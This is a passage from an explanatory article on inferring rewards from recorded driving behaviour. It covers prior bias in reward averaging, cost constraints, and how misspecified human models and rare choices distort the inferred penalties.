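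The result depends on which rewards go into the average. The set of rewards that fit the recordings is unbounded, so the engineer has to restrict it, and a restriction that looks neutral can favour some behaviour. In the obstacle-passing example, if every w from 0 to 10 is equally likely before any driving is recorded, the 1.0 m pass has a 50% chance of being best and the 0.5 m pass has a 10% chance. Lazzati and Metelli show that the most popular choice, which gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, has this kind of bias. They derive alternatives without it, along with formulas for the centroids and an algorithm that estimates them from recordings. Their support for the method consists of proofs and numerical simulations.

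Removing this bias makes the choice fairer, but it doesn't reveal what the expert wanted. If the driver in the first town cared about quiet roads, an average that includes a dislike of right turns can still send the car the wrong way. Lazzati and Metelli also let the engineer add a constraint in the new environment, but it limits the expected total of some cost, so individual trips can exceed the limit.

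### A wrong model of the driver

All of these inferences assume a model of how people turn their aims into actions. Some errors in the model do little harm. If drivers are twice as random as the model assumes, every inferred cost difference will be half its true size, but the ranking of paths will stay the same. An error that affects only one kind of situation is worse. If drivers underestimate the speed of cyclists and the model doesn't account for it, they will appear to care less about cyclists than they do.

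In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the effect of such errors. They proved that a small, adversarially chosen bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so that better models of people lead to better rewards.

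In the maximum-entropy model, a small difference in behaviour can produce a large difference in the inferred penalty. Suppose drivers choose between a risky gap and waiting. If they take the gap once in 100 times, its inferred penalty is 4.6 points higher than that of waiting. If they take it once in a million times, the difference is 13.8 points, three times as large, although the two groups of drivers behave the same way in at least 99% of cases. Ordinary recordings contain few examples of such rare choices, so they provide little evidence about how large the penalty should be.
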